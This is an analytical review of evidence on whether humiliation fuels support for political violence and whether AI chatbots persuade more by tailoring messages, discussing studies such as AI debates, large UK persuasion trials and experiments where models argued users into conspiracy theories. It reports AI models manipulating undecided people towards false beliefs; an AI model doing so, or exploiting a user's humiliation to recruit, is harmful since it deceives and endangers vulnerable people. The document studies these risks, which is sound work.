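A later project by Jasko and colleagues (2019) went beyond criminal records and asked people about their feelings and their views on violence. It surveyed 335 people in Sri Lanka, 260 in Morocco, and two samples of 379 and 334 in Indonesia. Each of the four surveys compared a more radical setting with a less radical one. The more radical setting was membership of a known extremist organization in Sri Lanka and Indonesia, and residence in an area known for terrorist recruitment in Morocco.

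People with a stronger quest for significance tended to support political violence more, and this link was stronger in the radical settings. The pattern was clearest for collective significance, the desire to restore respect to a humiliated group. The researchers had expected personal feelings of insignificance to matter less in such settings, unless people came to see their own troubles as part of the group's. They quote a woman from the feminist movement who had thought certain embarrassments were hers alone until she learned that other women shared them. Schuurman and colleagues describe a similar change in extremists, although the feminist example shows that this change need not lead to violence.

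These surveys cannot show that radical surroundings changed anyone's mind, because extremist organizations may attract people who already believe that violence is the answer to humiliation. The surveys also measured attitudes rather than conduct. Still, the results suggest that a humiliated chatbot user without radical contacts is at lower risk than one who already has them. They also suggest that exploiting personal humiliation is a less promising way to recruit than exploiting the humiliation of a group.

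### A year of life events

The most direct evidence on ordinary people comes from *Life events and change in support for political violence* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed the same 9,385 American adults in 2022 and 2023, so they could see whose support had changed. Thirty-five questions covered whether political violence was justified, whether respondents would take part in it and whether they expected to use a gun. In the second survey, respondents also reported which of 18 life events they had experienced in the past year.

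Support for violence fell among 20% of respondents, rose among 14% and stayed the same among 66%. Life events explained little of this change. After the researchers adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and the other events, only two of the 18 events were significantly associated with change. People whose finances had improved became slightly less supportive of violence, and people who had given up on politics became slightly more supportive.

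Several unpleasant events, including worsening finances, serious illness, burnout and the illness or death of someone close, made no significant difference to support for violence. Neither did marriage, a new job or the birth of a child or grandchild. People who had lost a job or had their hours cut became more supportive of violence than others, by 0.18 on the researchers' scale, but the difference shrank to 0.11 and was no longer significant after adjustment for other events. Arrest or imprisonment was associated with a much larger increase of 0.51, but only 57 people reported it and the estimate was too uncertain to be significant.

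Even the statistically significant effects were small. Wintemute and colleagues suggest that a change of 0.6 is big enough to matter, which corresponds to moving up one step on about a quarter of the questions. Giving up on politics was associated with an increase of 0.09, and better finances with a decrease of 0.07. Support rose by 0.19 more among people who had experienced five or more events, good or bad, than among those who had experienced none. The researchers think this is because people with five or more events were especially likely to have lost a job or been in trouble with the law.

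The study included so many comparisons that some statistically significant results probably arose by chance. Men who had made good new friends became more supportive of violence, for example, as did women who had had a positive experience with someone they considered an enemy. The researchers wonder whether close relationships were drawing these people towards violence, and recommend interviews to find out.

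They also looked separately at people who already had extreme views. Among respondents who had said in 2022 that violence was usually or always justified for at least one political aim, no single event made a significant difference. Among the 1,105 who had strongly approved of an extremist organization or movement, a major change in political beliefs was associated with a large fall of 0.53 in support for violence. This again suggests that beliefs matter more than circumstances, but the finding is nearly circular, since a change in political beliefs may include a change in views on violence.

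This design is better than any comparison of offenders for studying who becomes an extremist, because it covers people who mostly had no extremist history and requires them to remember only one year. The results are evidence against the idea that everyday setbacks commonly push people towards violence. They are weaker evidence about humiliation, because the researchers took most of the events from studies of why people *leave* extremism, and the list contained no divorce, rejection or public disgrace. The researchers also didn't ask whether people who lost a job felt worthless as a result.

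The median respondent was over 55, much older than a typical recruit, and may have settled their views on violence long ago. An average across thousands of people could also hide a strong reaction in a few of them.

### Humiliation among Palestinians

Two studies of Palestinians examined humiliation itself and reached opposite conclusions. *A checkpoint effect* (Longo, Canetti and Hite-Rubin, 2014) surveyed 599 people in 17 West Bank villages before and after Israel eased some travel restrictions in 2009. Some lived beside a checkpoint that was about to be eased, and the rest beside one that would stay as it was. Israel's choice of checkpoint was unrelated to the villagers' attitudes, so the researchers could treat the change much like an experiment.

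They measured the change in attitudes near the eased checkpoint and subtracted the change near the other one. This removes the influence of any event that affected both places equally, such as national news. Easing the checkpoint made people less likely to support violence, and the researchers checked the result against a separate panel of 1,200 people. They suggest that support fell because easing the checkpoint reduced humiliation.

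According to Good Authority's *Israeli checkpoints fuel support for violence* (2014), support for violence fell among villagers who no longer had to pass a checkpoint and rose among those who still did. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from that increase. The villagers who still had to pass a checkpoint may have resented seeing others move freely, or something else may have happened near their checkpoint. With only two checkpoints, it is hard to tell. Easing a checkpoint also makes it quicker to reach work, school or relatives, so less humiliation is only one possible reason for the fall in support.

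Ginges and Atran (2008), in *Humiliation and the Inertia Effect*, measured humiliation more directly. In 2005 a Palestinian research centre surveyed 1,264 Muslim adults for them. Participants chose two words from a list of 15 that best described their reaction to each of seven aspects of the Israeli occupation, such as checkpoints and house demolitions. Those who chose "humiliation" more often received a higher score. Participants then used the same list to describe how they felt on hearing of suicide attacks against Israelis.

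Half of the participants chose "joy" first. The odds of choosing it first were about 40% lower among those with high humiliation scores than among everyone else. High scorers were also less likely to believe that Islam supports such attacks. Humiliation was not associated with pride in the attacks, or with greater support for them on any measure.

A second study tested cause and effect with 720 students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers randomly varied whether students answered a question about waiting at checkpoints before or after one about suicide attacks. Among students who found checkpoints humiliating, answering the checkpoint question first cut the odds of reporting joy at the attacks by about 40%. The order did not affect joy among the other students, or pride in either group.

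Ginges and Atran call this an inertia effect. In their view, humiliation is a public loss of power, and people who feel powerless tend not to act, whether for war or for peace. In another study, students who felt humiliated by a proposed peace deal were less willing to support it but no more supportive of violent opposition. Significance quest theory allows for a similar withdrawal when people see no way to matter again.

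The study's measure of humiliation weakens its conclusion. Participants could choose only two words for each event, so those who chose "humiliation" had less room for "anger" or "revenge". People who scored low on humiliation may therefore have been furious rather than unaffected, and the study may show that humiliated people are less supportive of violence than angry ones. Joy is also an imperfect measure of support, since a painful reminder could dampen anyone's joy without changing their opinion of the attacks.

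Anger could reconcile the two sets of findings. Checkpoints may increase support for violence by making people angry, even if those who mainly feel humiliated become passive. *Oppression and resistance*, a two-wave survey of Palestinians, supports this reading. During a period of relative calm, anger was associated with support for violent resistance, while humiliation was not. These findings concern humiliation shared by a whole population, and a private rejection in a peaceful country may have different effects.

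Militants often say that humiliation drove them to violence. Ginges and Atran suggest that they may be wrong about their own motives, or may have seen others humiliated without feeling humiliated themselves. A third possibility, which Ginges and Atran raise but did not test, is that humiliated people become passive at first but turn more violent than others if a charismatic leader or an ideology later makes them feel powerful. In that case, a humiliated person without such an influence would pose little danger, and the risk from a chatbot would depend on whether it could make that person feel powerful.

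## What experiments and pooled studies show

Humiliated people differ from others in many ways besides the humiliation, and field studies can never account for all of them. To avoid this problem, experimenters randomly choose which volunteers recall a humiliation or play a game in which the other players ignore them. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the task is the likely cause. But researchers cannot ethically ruin someone's reputation to see whether they join a violent movement, so they create small losses and ask for opinions in the same session.

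### Recalled humiliation and the desire for certainty

*The road to extremism* (Webber, Babush and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that humiliated people turn to extremism because they want certainty. If so, a loss of significance should increase their need for closure (the desire for a firm answer), which should make them more extreme.

The researchers first surveyed imprisoned Islamist militants in the Philippines and imprisoned Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Kruglanski and colleagues report that prisoners who felt they had failed personally supported extremism more. The surveys measured everything at the same time, so it is unclear what came first. A prisoner who still believes in the armed struggle may find prison more humiliating than one who no longer does, and prison could increase anyone's desire for certainty.

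In the experiments, some of the American volunteers recalled a time when they had felt humiliated, and participants then answered questions about their need for closure and their political views. Proponents of the theory have described the results in two ways. According to Kruglanski and colleagues, students who had recalled a humiliation endorsed their own side's extreme positions more strongly than the control group did, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. The ISSEP essay instead emphasizes the role of need for closure. Humiliated participants reported a greater need for closure, and people with a greater need for closure held more extreme views.

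Webber and colleagues conclude that humiliation can increase extremism by raising need for closure. This doesn't establish that humiliation makes people more extreme overall. If it also made them passive, as Ginges and Atran believe, the two effects might cancel out.

Researchers test a path like this with mediation analysis. They estimate how much the humiliation task raises need for closure and how much more extreme people with a high need for closure are among those given the same task, then multiply the two numbers. Because participants were randomly assigned to recall a humiliation, a rise in need for closure is good evidence that the task caused it. But need for closure itself was not randomly assigned, so participants who wanted more certainty may have been more extreme for some other reason, such as being angrier or more authoritarian. A significant result is therefore consistent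 with humiliation increasing extremism through need for closure, but does not prove it.

A better test is to change people's need for closure directly. The University of Oslo describes two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers committed to their predictions and analysis in advance. In France, manipulating need for closure affected violent extremist outcomes. In Pakistan, making people feel that their culture was under threat raised both need for closure and violent extremist outcomes. This is good evidence that a desire for certainty can make people more extreme, but a threat to a whole culture is very different from a personal humiliation.

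However, the surveys for *Radicalization Leading to Violence* found almost no correlation between need for closure and support for political violence in Canada (0.04), Pakistan (−0.07) or Spain (0.00). The findings may differ because the surveys measured a lasting trait, whereas the experiments created a temporary state. People who always like firm answers may be no more extreme than others, even if a sudden need for certainty makes someone more receptive for a while.

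The American experiments also measured political extremity, which need not involve violence. For example, a Democrat could become more committed to Democratic values after recalling a humiliation without moving towards terrorism.

### Alienation and support for violence

*Radicalization Leading to Violence* also includes an experiment that measured support for violence itself. Its earlier surveys found that people who felt more alienated from society tended to support political violence more, with correlations of 0.59 among 470 Canadians, 0.31 among 422 Pakistani students and 0.25 among 233 Spaniards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, here about 35%, 10% and 6%. The surveys don't show which came first, since people who favour violence may reject a society that condemns it.

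For the experiment, Bélanger's team recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 319 of them. One group wrote about a time when they had tried to distance themselves from the average American and not identified with American culture. The control group wrote about a toothache. Both groups then rated statements such as "Violence is necessary for social change" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

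Average support for violence was 2.47 in the alienation group and 2.21 in the control group, a difference of 0.26 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of about 1.20, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, gives a standardized difference of about 0.2. The two groups' answers therefore overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen person from the alienation group would have a higher score than one from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the task had made no difference. Both averages were well below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still disagreed with political violence.

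The paper reports a p-value of 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056. If the writing task had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 18. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between zero and twice the estimate.

The groups were also unequal, with 130 people in the alienation group and 189 in the control group. Thirty-four recruits had dropped out without completing the writing task. If people who had never felt alienated were more likely to drop out, the alienation group would have ended up with more people who already felt alienated, and some of the difference between the groups would not be due to the task.

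The researchers also asked why alienation might increase support for violence. Participants who wrote about alienation agreed more that violence can be morally justified, for example when a group's honour is threatened, but were no more likely to dehumanize others. The writing task raised this agreement by 0.37 points, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.08 points more support for violence. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 0.03 points through moral justification, about a ninth of the total difference of 0.26. Moral justification may be part of the explanation, but most of the effect, if it is real, came about in some other way. The researchers call the effects relatively weak and in need of replication.

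One would expect a small effect from a short writing task that raised alienation by only about half a standard deviation. Real alienation can last for years. But the task also asked people to remember distancing *themselves* from others, which could be a proud memory. Someone who turned away from American culture on principle may not have lost any significance by doing so.

### Exclusion and willingness to act

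An experiment in Spain involved people much closer to recruitment. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) surveyed 535 young men of Moroccan origin in and around Barcelona. Of these, 267 were willing to protest violently, give money to a militant group, join one or fight on their own to defend values that jihadist groups promote. These men reported more personal grievances than the others (a standardized difference of 0.31). The gap was larger for the belief that their group was superior and deserved special treatment (0.45).

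Thirty-eight of the 267 agreed to take part in the experiment. The researchers first worked out which values each man held sacred, meaning he would not give them up even for material benefits to his community. Each man rated how willing he was to fight and die for six sacred values and six others, on a scale from 1 to 7. The men then played a two-minute online ball game with three supposed players, who had Spanish names and faces. Half of the men received the ball only twice in 30 throws, and the other half received it a third of the time. Finally, all the men rated the values again in a brain scanner.

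The excluded men became more willing to fight and die for values that were not sacred to them, relative to their sacred values and to the changes in the control group (p = 0.019). Their willingness to fight for sacred values did not increase similarly, although the average rating was more than two points below the maximum. They were also not significantly more likely to treat additional values as sacred afterwards.

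This suggests that exclusion makes people with radical sympathies more willing to fight for causes they hold less firmly. The experiment is the most relevant one for recruitment, but it had only 19 men in each group, and the researchers described their hypothesis as exploratory. All the participants already sympathized with jihadist causes, so it cannot show how others would react. Because the other players appeared to be Spanish, the men may also have felt rejected as Moroccans or Muslims rather than as individuals. They indicated their willingness to fight and die by pressing a button, which required no actual sacrifice.

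Knapton, Renström and Lindén (2022), in *The abortion divide*, studied a more common kind of exclusion, living among people who disagree with you. They surveyed more than 500 Americans in states where a majority either opposed or supported abortion. Participants who held the minority opinion in their state reported slightly less belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning. They were also more willing to join an occupation, vandalize buildings or post offensive material for an activist group (standardized difference of 0.19).

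However, people in the minority did not endorse extreme methods significantly more than people in the majority. The study was a quasi-experiment that did not randomly assign participants to states, so opponents of abortion in Massachusetts may differ from those in Alabama in education, religion or income. The researchers also did not measure significance loss directly. Vandalism and offensive posts are far less serious than terrorism. A study that PsyPost describes found similarly mild effects of political exclusion, such as avoiding opponents and being hostile online.

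Other experiments suggest that how people respond to a loss depends on what those around them value. Kruglanski and colleagues describe one in which participants who had failed at a task responded harmlessly, coming to see themselves as more connected to other people. In several others, frustrating people's goals increased support for guns and war only among participants without a college education. The researchers treat education as a sign of whether people's social circles approve of violence. That fits their theory, but education is also related to income, age and many other factors.

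### What the averages show

Single experiments are often small, so researchers also pool results from many studies. In *Significance Quest*, Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024) pooled 42 studies of violent extremism. They found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and weakly with the need for significance, which most of this research has examined through losses. All four associations were statistically significant, but detecting them depended on how researchers had measured or manipulated each element.

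The same group's systematic review, *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, found support for the theory in 74 of its 84 studies and contrary findings in 29. The evidence linking loss to extremism was particularly inconsistent, more so than the evidence linking extremism to the quest for significance. A small average effect can hide such disagreement, because it can combine studies that find a clear effect with studies that find none.

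Loss of significance was also more consistently linked to network than to extremism or narrative. People who have lost significance may look for company before they look for a cause. If so, an extremist group would have more to offer them than a chatbot would.

*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) covered a wider range of needs, including belonging, self-esteem, respect and meaning. It pooled 248 results from 30,082 people. The overall correlation with extremism was 0.02, which was not statistically significant, but this figure combines two opposite patterns. People whose needs were satisfied tended to be less extreme (−0.09), while people with a strong desire for belonging, respect and so on tended to be more extreme (0.21).

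These correlations are far too weak to identify future terrorists. Squaring them shows that satisfaction of needs accounts for 0.8% of the variation in extremism, and desire for about 4.4%. If both desire and extremism follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average desire would also be above average in extremism, compared with about 43% of people with below-average desire. For satisfaction, the figures would be about 47% and 53%.

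Results also varied widely between studies. Wood and Hales estimate that in a new population, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.59 for desire and from −0.50 to 0.36 for satisfaction. So in some groups, people whose needs are met may be more extreme than those whose needs are not.

The need for reputation and respect, the closest to the need for significance, had a correlation of 0.08 with extremism, which was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against significance quest theory, because the average again combines measures of satisfaction with measures of desire. The comparison of ideologies has the same problem. Needs correlated positively with Islamist extremism (0.19) and negatively with far-left extremism (−0.21), but this could be because studies of Islamists more often measured desire and studies of the far left more often measured satisfaction.

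The larger correlation for desire may also be partly an artefact of questionnaires. Most of these studies compared people's answers about their needs with their answers about extremism, often from the same sitting. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If that tendency accounted for 10% of the variation in answers on both scales, it would produce a correlation of 0.10 even if needs and extremism were unrelated, which is nearly half of the correlation Wood and Hales found. Mood can have a similar effect, since someone who is angry that day may report both a stronger wish for respect and more sympathy for violence. Researchers can reduce the problem by wording some statements in the opposite direction, measuring needs and extremism weeks apart, or using records of conduct instead of a second questionnaire.

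Only two of the 248 results concerned behaviour, such as the number of people someone had killed. The rest concerned beliefs, intentions, support for violent acts, and support for a group or willingness to join one. Wood and Hales found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, which makes the averages more trustworthy as measures of opinions and intentions.

### How much of premise 1 survives

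There is only weak evidence that losing personal significance makes people in general more open to violent extremism. Losses induced in experiments have small effects, the association across pooled studies is weak and inconsistent, and Wintemute's survey found that ordinary setbacks rarely changed people's support for violence over a year. Severe humiliations could still make people more open to violent extremism, but no experiment can ethically reproduce them.

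The evidence is stronger for people who already have a cause or radical contacts. The excluded men in Barcelona became more willing to fight for some of their values, and in Jasko's research losses predicted violence among American extremists. Wood and Hales found a correlation of 0.19 in samples of extremists and almost exactly zero in other samples. The difference was statistically significant, but the correlation among extremists narrowly missed statistical significance and combined measures of satisfaction and desire. Each of these findings has serious weaknesses, but together they suggest that a loss probably does more to intensify an existing commitment than to create one.

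Craving significance is more strongly and consistently associated with extremism than losing it is. But this evidence comes mostly from questionnaires, and it does not show that a loss caused the craving. Extremist movements may teach their followers to want glory, in which case the craving would result from radicalization rather than cause it.

Small average effects could still matter because violent extremists are rare. If support for violence follows a bell curve and a humiliation raises everyone's support by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the original average would nearly double, from about 13 in 10,000 to about 26. This calculation concerns opinions rather than conduct, and it assumes that the effect lasts and is as large among people near the extreme as among everyone else, which the experiments have not shown.

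Suppose one in 100,000 people would otherwise turn to violence. Even if a humiliation doubled that risk, only two in 100,000 humiliated people would do so. Knowing that a user had been humiliated would therefore barely help a recruiter, or a system designed to detect radicalization, identify who might turn to violence. It would be far more informative if a user who had lost his job also wrote that he wanted the people responsible to fear him.

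## Does fitting the message to the person make AI more persuasive?

Even if a personal loss may be a poor predictor of who will turn to violence, it could still help someone persuade the person who suffered it. Testing premise 2, that AI is more persuasive when it tailors its message to the listener, requires comparing tailored and untailored versions of the same AI. Several of the best-known studies make other comparisons, such as between a tailored AI and a human, so their headline figures do not measure how much tailoring adds.

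### Four kinds of personalization

Suppose a recruiter sets up a chatbot to win over a 45-year-old man without a degree who lost his warehouse job last month. The chatbot could tailor its message to his demographic group, making the same case it would make to any man of his age and education. It could fit the message to his personality or values, for example by stressing loyalty if loyalty matters to him. It could adapt to what he says during the conversation, such as an objection. Or it could build the whole case around his dismissal and how insignificant it made him feel.

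Researchers have tested the first two kinds directly, but they have tested the third mostly as one part of conversation in general. The fourth, tailoring the message to recent damage to the person's standing, matters most for humiliated users and appears to be untested.

Research from before chatbots gives some reason to expect tailoring to work. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which materials tailored to readers' demographics, behaviour and psychology were more effective at changing health behaviour. The paper describes the evidence on AI as mixed.

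### The 81% figure

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

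When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans who had no information about each other. The odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the information and 15.7% lower for humans with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same baseline.

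The 81.2% therefore combines two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and then giving GPT-4 the information. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the second change and gives 1.49, a 49% increase in the odds. The original article reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04), but in an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues explain that this was a calculation error. The correct increase is 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07). They now write that the comparison cannot conclusively establish any added advantage from personalization. The experiment was probably too small to show whether personalization helps, since its results fit both no benefit and a doubling of the odds.

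The misreading has already affected other research. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, mention that the comparison was with a human persuader but still credit the whole 81.2% to personalization. They used that figure to calculate how many participants their experiment needed.

### What a rise in odds means for a rare belief

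Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, or a chance of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, about 64%. A 10% chance has odds of 1/9, and the same increase raises the chance to about 17%. The table also shows the smaller increase for personalization alone.

| Starting chance | Odds up 81.2% (tailored GPT-4 against a human) | Odds up 48.7% (tailored against untailored GPT-4) |
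|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 60% |
| 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

The same increase in odds that would raise a belief's share from 50% to 64% of people would raise a belief held by one in 10,000 by less than 0.01 percentage points. Among a million people, that would still mean about 80 more believers.

But the last row is right only if the odds would rise by the same proportion for a rare belief as for school uniforms, and there is no good reason to think they would. Salvi and colleagues started with 60 topics and removed the ten on which people were most unanimous, then the 20 that were least debatable. A proposal to kill civilians for a cause would have been among the first ten. One good argument may be enough to persuade someone who is undecided about uniforms, but to persuade someone who rejects terrorism, an argument would have to overcome their moral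 objections, the risk of prison and what they know their family would think.

In the debates, tailored GPT-4's estimated advantage over human debaters fell to 64.2% on the ten topics where people's views were strongest, but the confidence interval, from −14.7% to +216.1%, is too wide to show that strong opinions reduce the effect. Tailored messages could be more persuasive than the debates suggest for a person who already half believes an extremist narrative and is looking for reasons to accept it, but few experiments include such people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most work on AI persuasion has concerned public policy and used samples from the United States and Britain.

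### What larger experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that had a far better chance of detecting a small effect. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them.

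The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations together with that information and nine demographic and political details about each participant. In the third, they used a separate scoring model, which had the same details, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

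Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method in any of the experiments added more than one point. The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect than personalization, raising persuasion from 8.34 points to 10.60. Further training aimed at persuasion also had a larger effect, increasing persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

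This result is consistent with the findings from the debates. If participants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, a gain of 0.43 would correspond to a rise in odds of roughly 3%, which lies within the corrected interval. The small experiment was compatible with anything from no effect to a large one, and the large experiments point to the bottom of that range. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings also conflict because researchers personalize in different ways, some using a person's initial opinion and others using demographics. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both and found little benefit from either.

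Results for personality and values are somewhat more favourable. In the four studies in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote marketing, political and health messages to match people's personality traits, political orientation or moral concerns, and these messages influenced attitudes and intentions. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to compare advertisements designed for people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time and a human expert's 48.9%. This shows that AI can tailor about as well as an expert, but not that tailoring helps. In a second study, which instead used general techniques such as appeals to authority and consensus, participants chose the AI's advertisements 59.1% of the time. That study also used a different kind of advertisement,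 so the improvement may have other causes.

### When the guess is wrong

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of questionnaire opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read six social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

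In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, tailored posts raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent.

Both experiments used the same AI posts, and only the human-written posts were new. The different result in the second experiment must therefore come from the new participants, the new human-written posts or chance, rather than from better tailoring by the AI. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55.

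So a wrong guess about the person may hurt an AI's case more than a right one helps it. A recruiter working from a bought list of names would often guess wrong, for instance by consoling a man over a divorce he was glad of. An ordinary chatbot has less need to guess if the user has just described the divorce and how it felt.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (a standardized difference of 0.02, p = 0.53). But the studies varied widely, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The meta-analysis also cannot settle premise 2, because only one of its 12 estimates, from Salvi's comparison of tailored GPT-4 with human debaters, involved personalization.

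### The effect of conversation

Conversing with people makes an AI much more persuasive than having their details in advance does. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by the AI instead of conversing with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

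Part of this advantage could come from personalization of the third kind, since a model in conversation can answer the objections a person raises. Even the "unpersonalized" models in these experiments could do that. The 0.43 points therefore measure what having information about the person *in advance* adds to a conversation that already adapts to them, and the total benefit of adapting could be larger.

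Conversations also hold people's attention for longer and contain more information than written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o's conversations would have needed about ten more claims than its written message to produce the 2.94-point gap, but conversations across all models averaged only 5.6 claims. The extra information therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, though the estimate comes from comparing different styles of argument and may not apply here. A fairer test would compare conversation with a written message that took as long to read and made as many claims.

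Newer models are persuasive without any profile of the listener. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, an AI conversation raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the AI had more time to persuade people. Instructions to use more information made some models more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive.

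Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closest to testing whether an AI can exploit a person's moment-to-moment state of mind. They gave 24 volunteers virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each volunteer had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions, and the chatbot received the measurements in two of those conversations. Volunteers moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%).

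The difference is large but comes from very few people. Only the chatbot with the measurements was also told to infer the volunteer's state and adapt its tone, so these instructions might have caused the difference. A preliminary test makes this less likely. Judges noticed adaptation to emotion in almost all comparisons when a chatbot had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The chatbot with the measurements also asked fewer questions, so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive.

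### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are the closest substitute for extremism that researchers can ethically use, because both blame hidden enemies and contradict what most people accept. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. An AI then argued either for or against the theory.

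In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. The three newer models that generally complied raised it more, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.2 points, Grok 4 at 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro at 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, so some of their larger effect may come from the length of their messages.

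One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the conversation, the participant was 99% sure and had written that people needed to stand up to those in power. Such changes were unusual, with 7% of those who heard the case for a theory in the first experiment moving by 40 points or more.

These effects are much larger than any that personalization has produced, but they don't measure what tailoring contributed. Every conversation started from the participant's own description of the theory, and no comparison group talked to an AI that lacked this description. The study also had no group without a persuasive conversation, though earlier studies of the same kind found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

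The results also suggest why demographic tailoring achieves so little. Participants' politics, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with how much the AI persuaded them. People who trusted AI were persuaded more, and frequent AI users were persuaded less. There is little sign that an AI needs information about a person's demographic group to persuade them, though people of different ages or parties could still respond to different arguments.

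Two other limits call for caution in applying this to extremism. All the participants were already undecided, so the experiments cannot show whether AI could persuade someone who rejects an extremist narrative. They are more relevant to a user who has met the narrative elsewhere and half believes it. The theories also involved no call to action, and participants' willingness to take even the small step of posting about them changed little. The share willing to publish a post in favour of their theory rose by about nine percentage points after talking to either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant.

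The effects were also reversible. In the first experiment, when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from an AI that had the full transcript. A person who talks only to the chatbot that misled them wouldn't get that correction.

### Does premise 2 hold?

In its general form, premise 2 is true but adds little to the risk. Information about a person's demographics and opinions makes AI slightly more persuasive on average. Conversation makes a much bigger difference, and an AI that knows nothing about the person at the start can still achieve much of that effect. Keeping personal data from a chatbot would therefore do little to make it less persuasive, though it may have other benefits.

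The narrower claim, that an AI could persuade people better by exploiting a recent humiliation, remains open. None of these experiments gave an AI information about such a loss and measured whether its arguments then worked better. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In this trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days, and for some of them the chatbot had a profile from a long survey that included questions about life events. But the researchers studied closeness, reliance and willingness to share personal information, and did not try to win anyone over to a cause. After the model amplified emotions in a pilot, they also told it not to, so the trial cannot show how a model without that instruction would respond to a painful story.

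Tailoring a message to a person's loss may persuade more than tailoring it to demographics. If a man has been fired, that is on his mind and is more specific to him than his age or party, which he shares with millions of people. If significance quest theory is right, losing his job may also have left him wanting the sense of significance that a violent movement offers. An argument about tuition fees has no comparable need to exploit, so the small effects of tailoring on policy questions may underestimate what tailoring to a loss could do.

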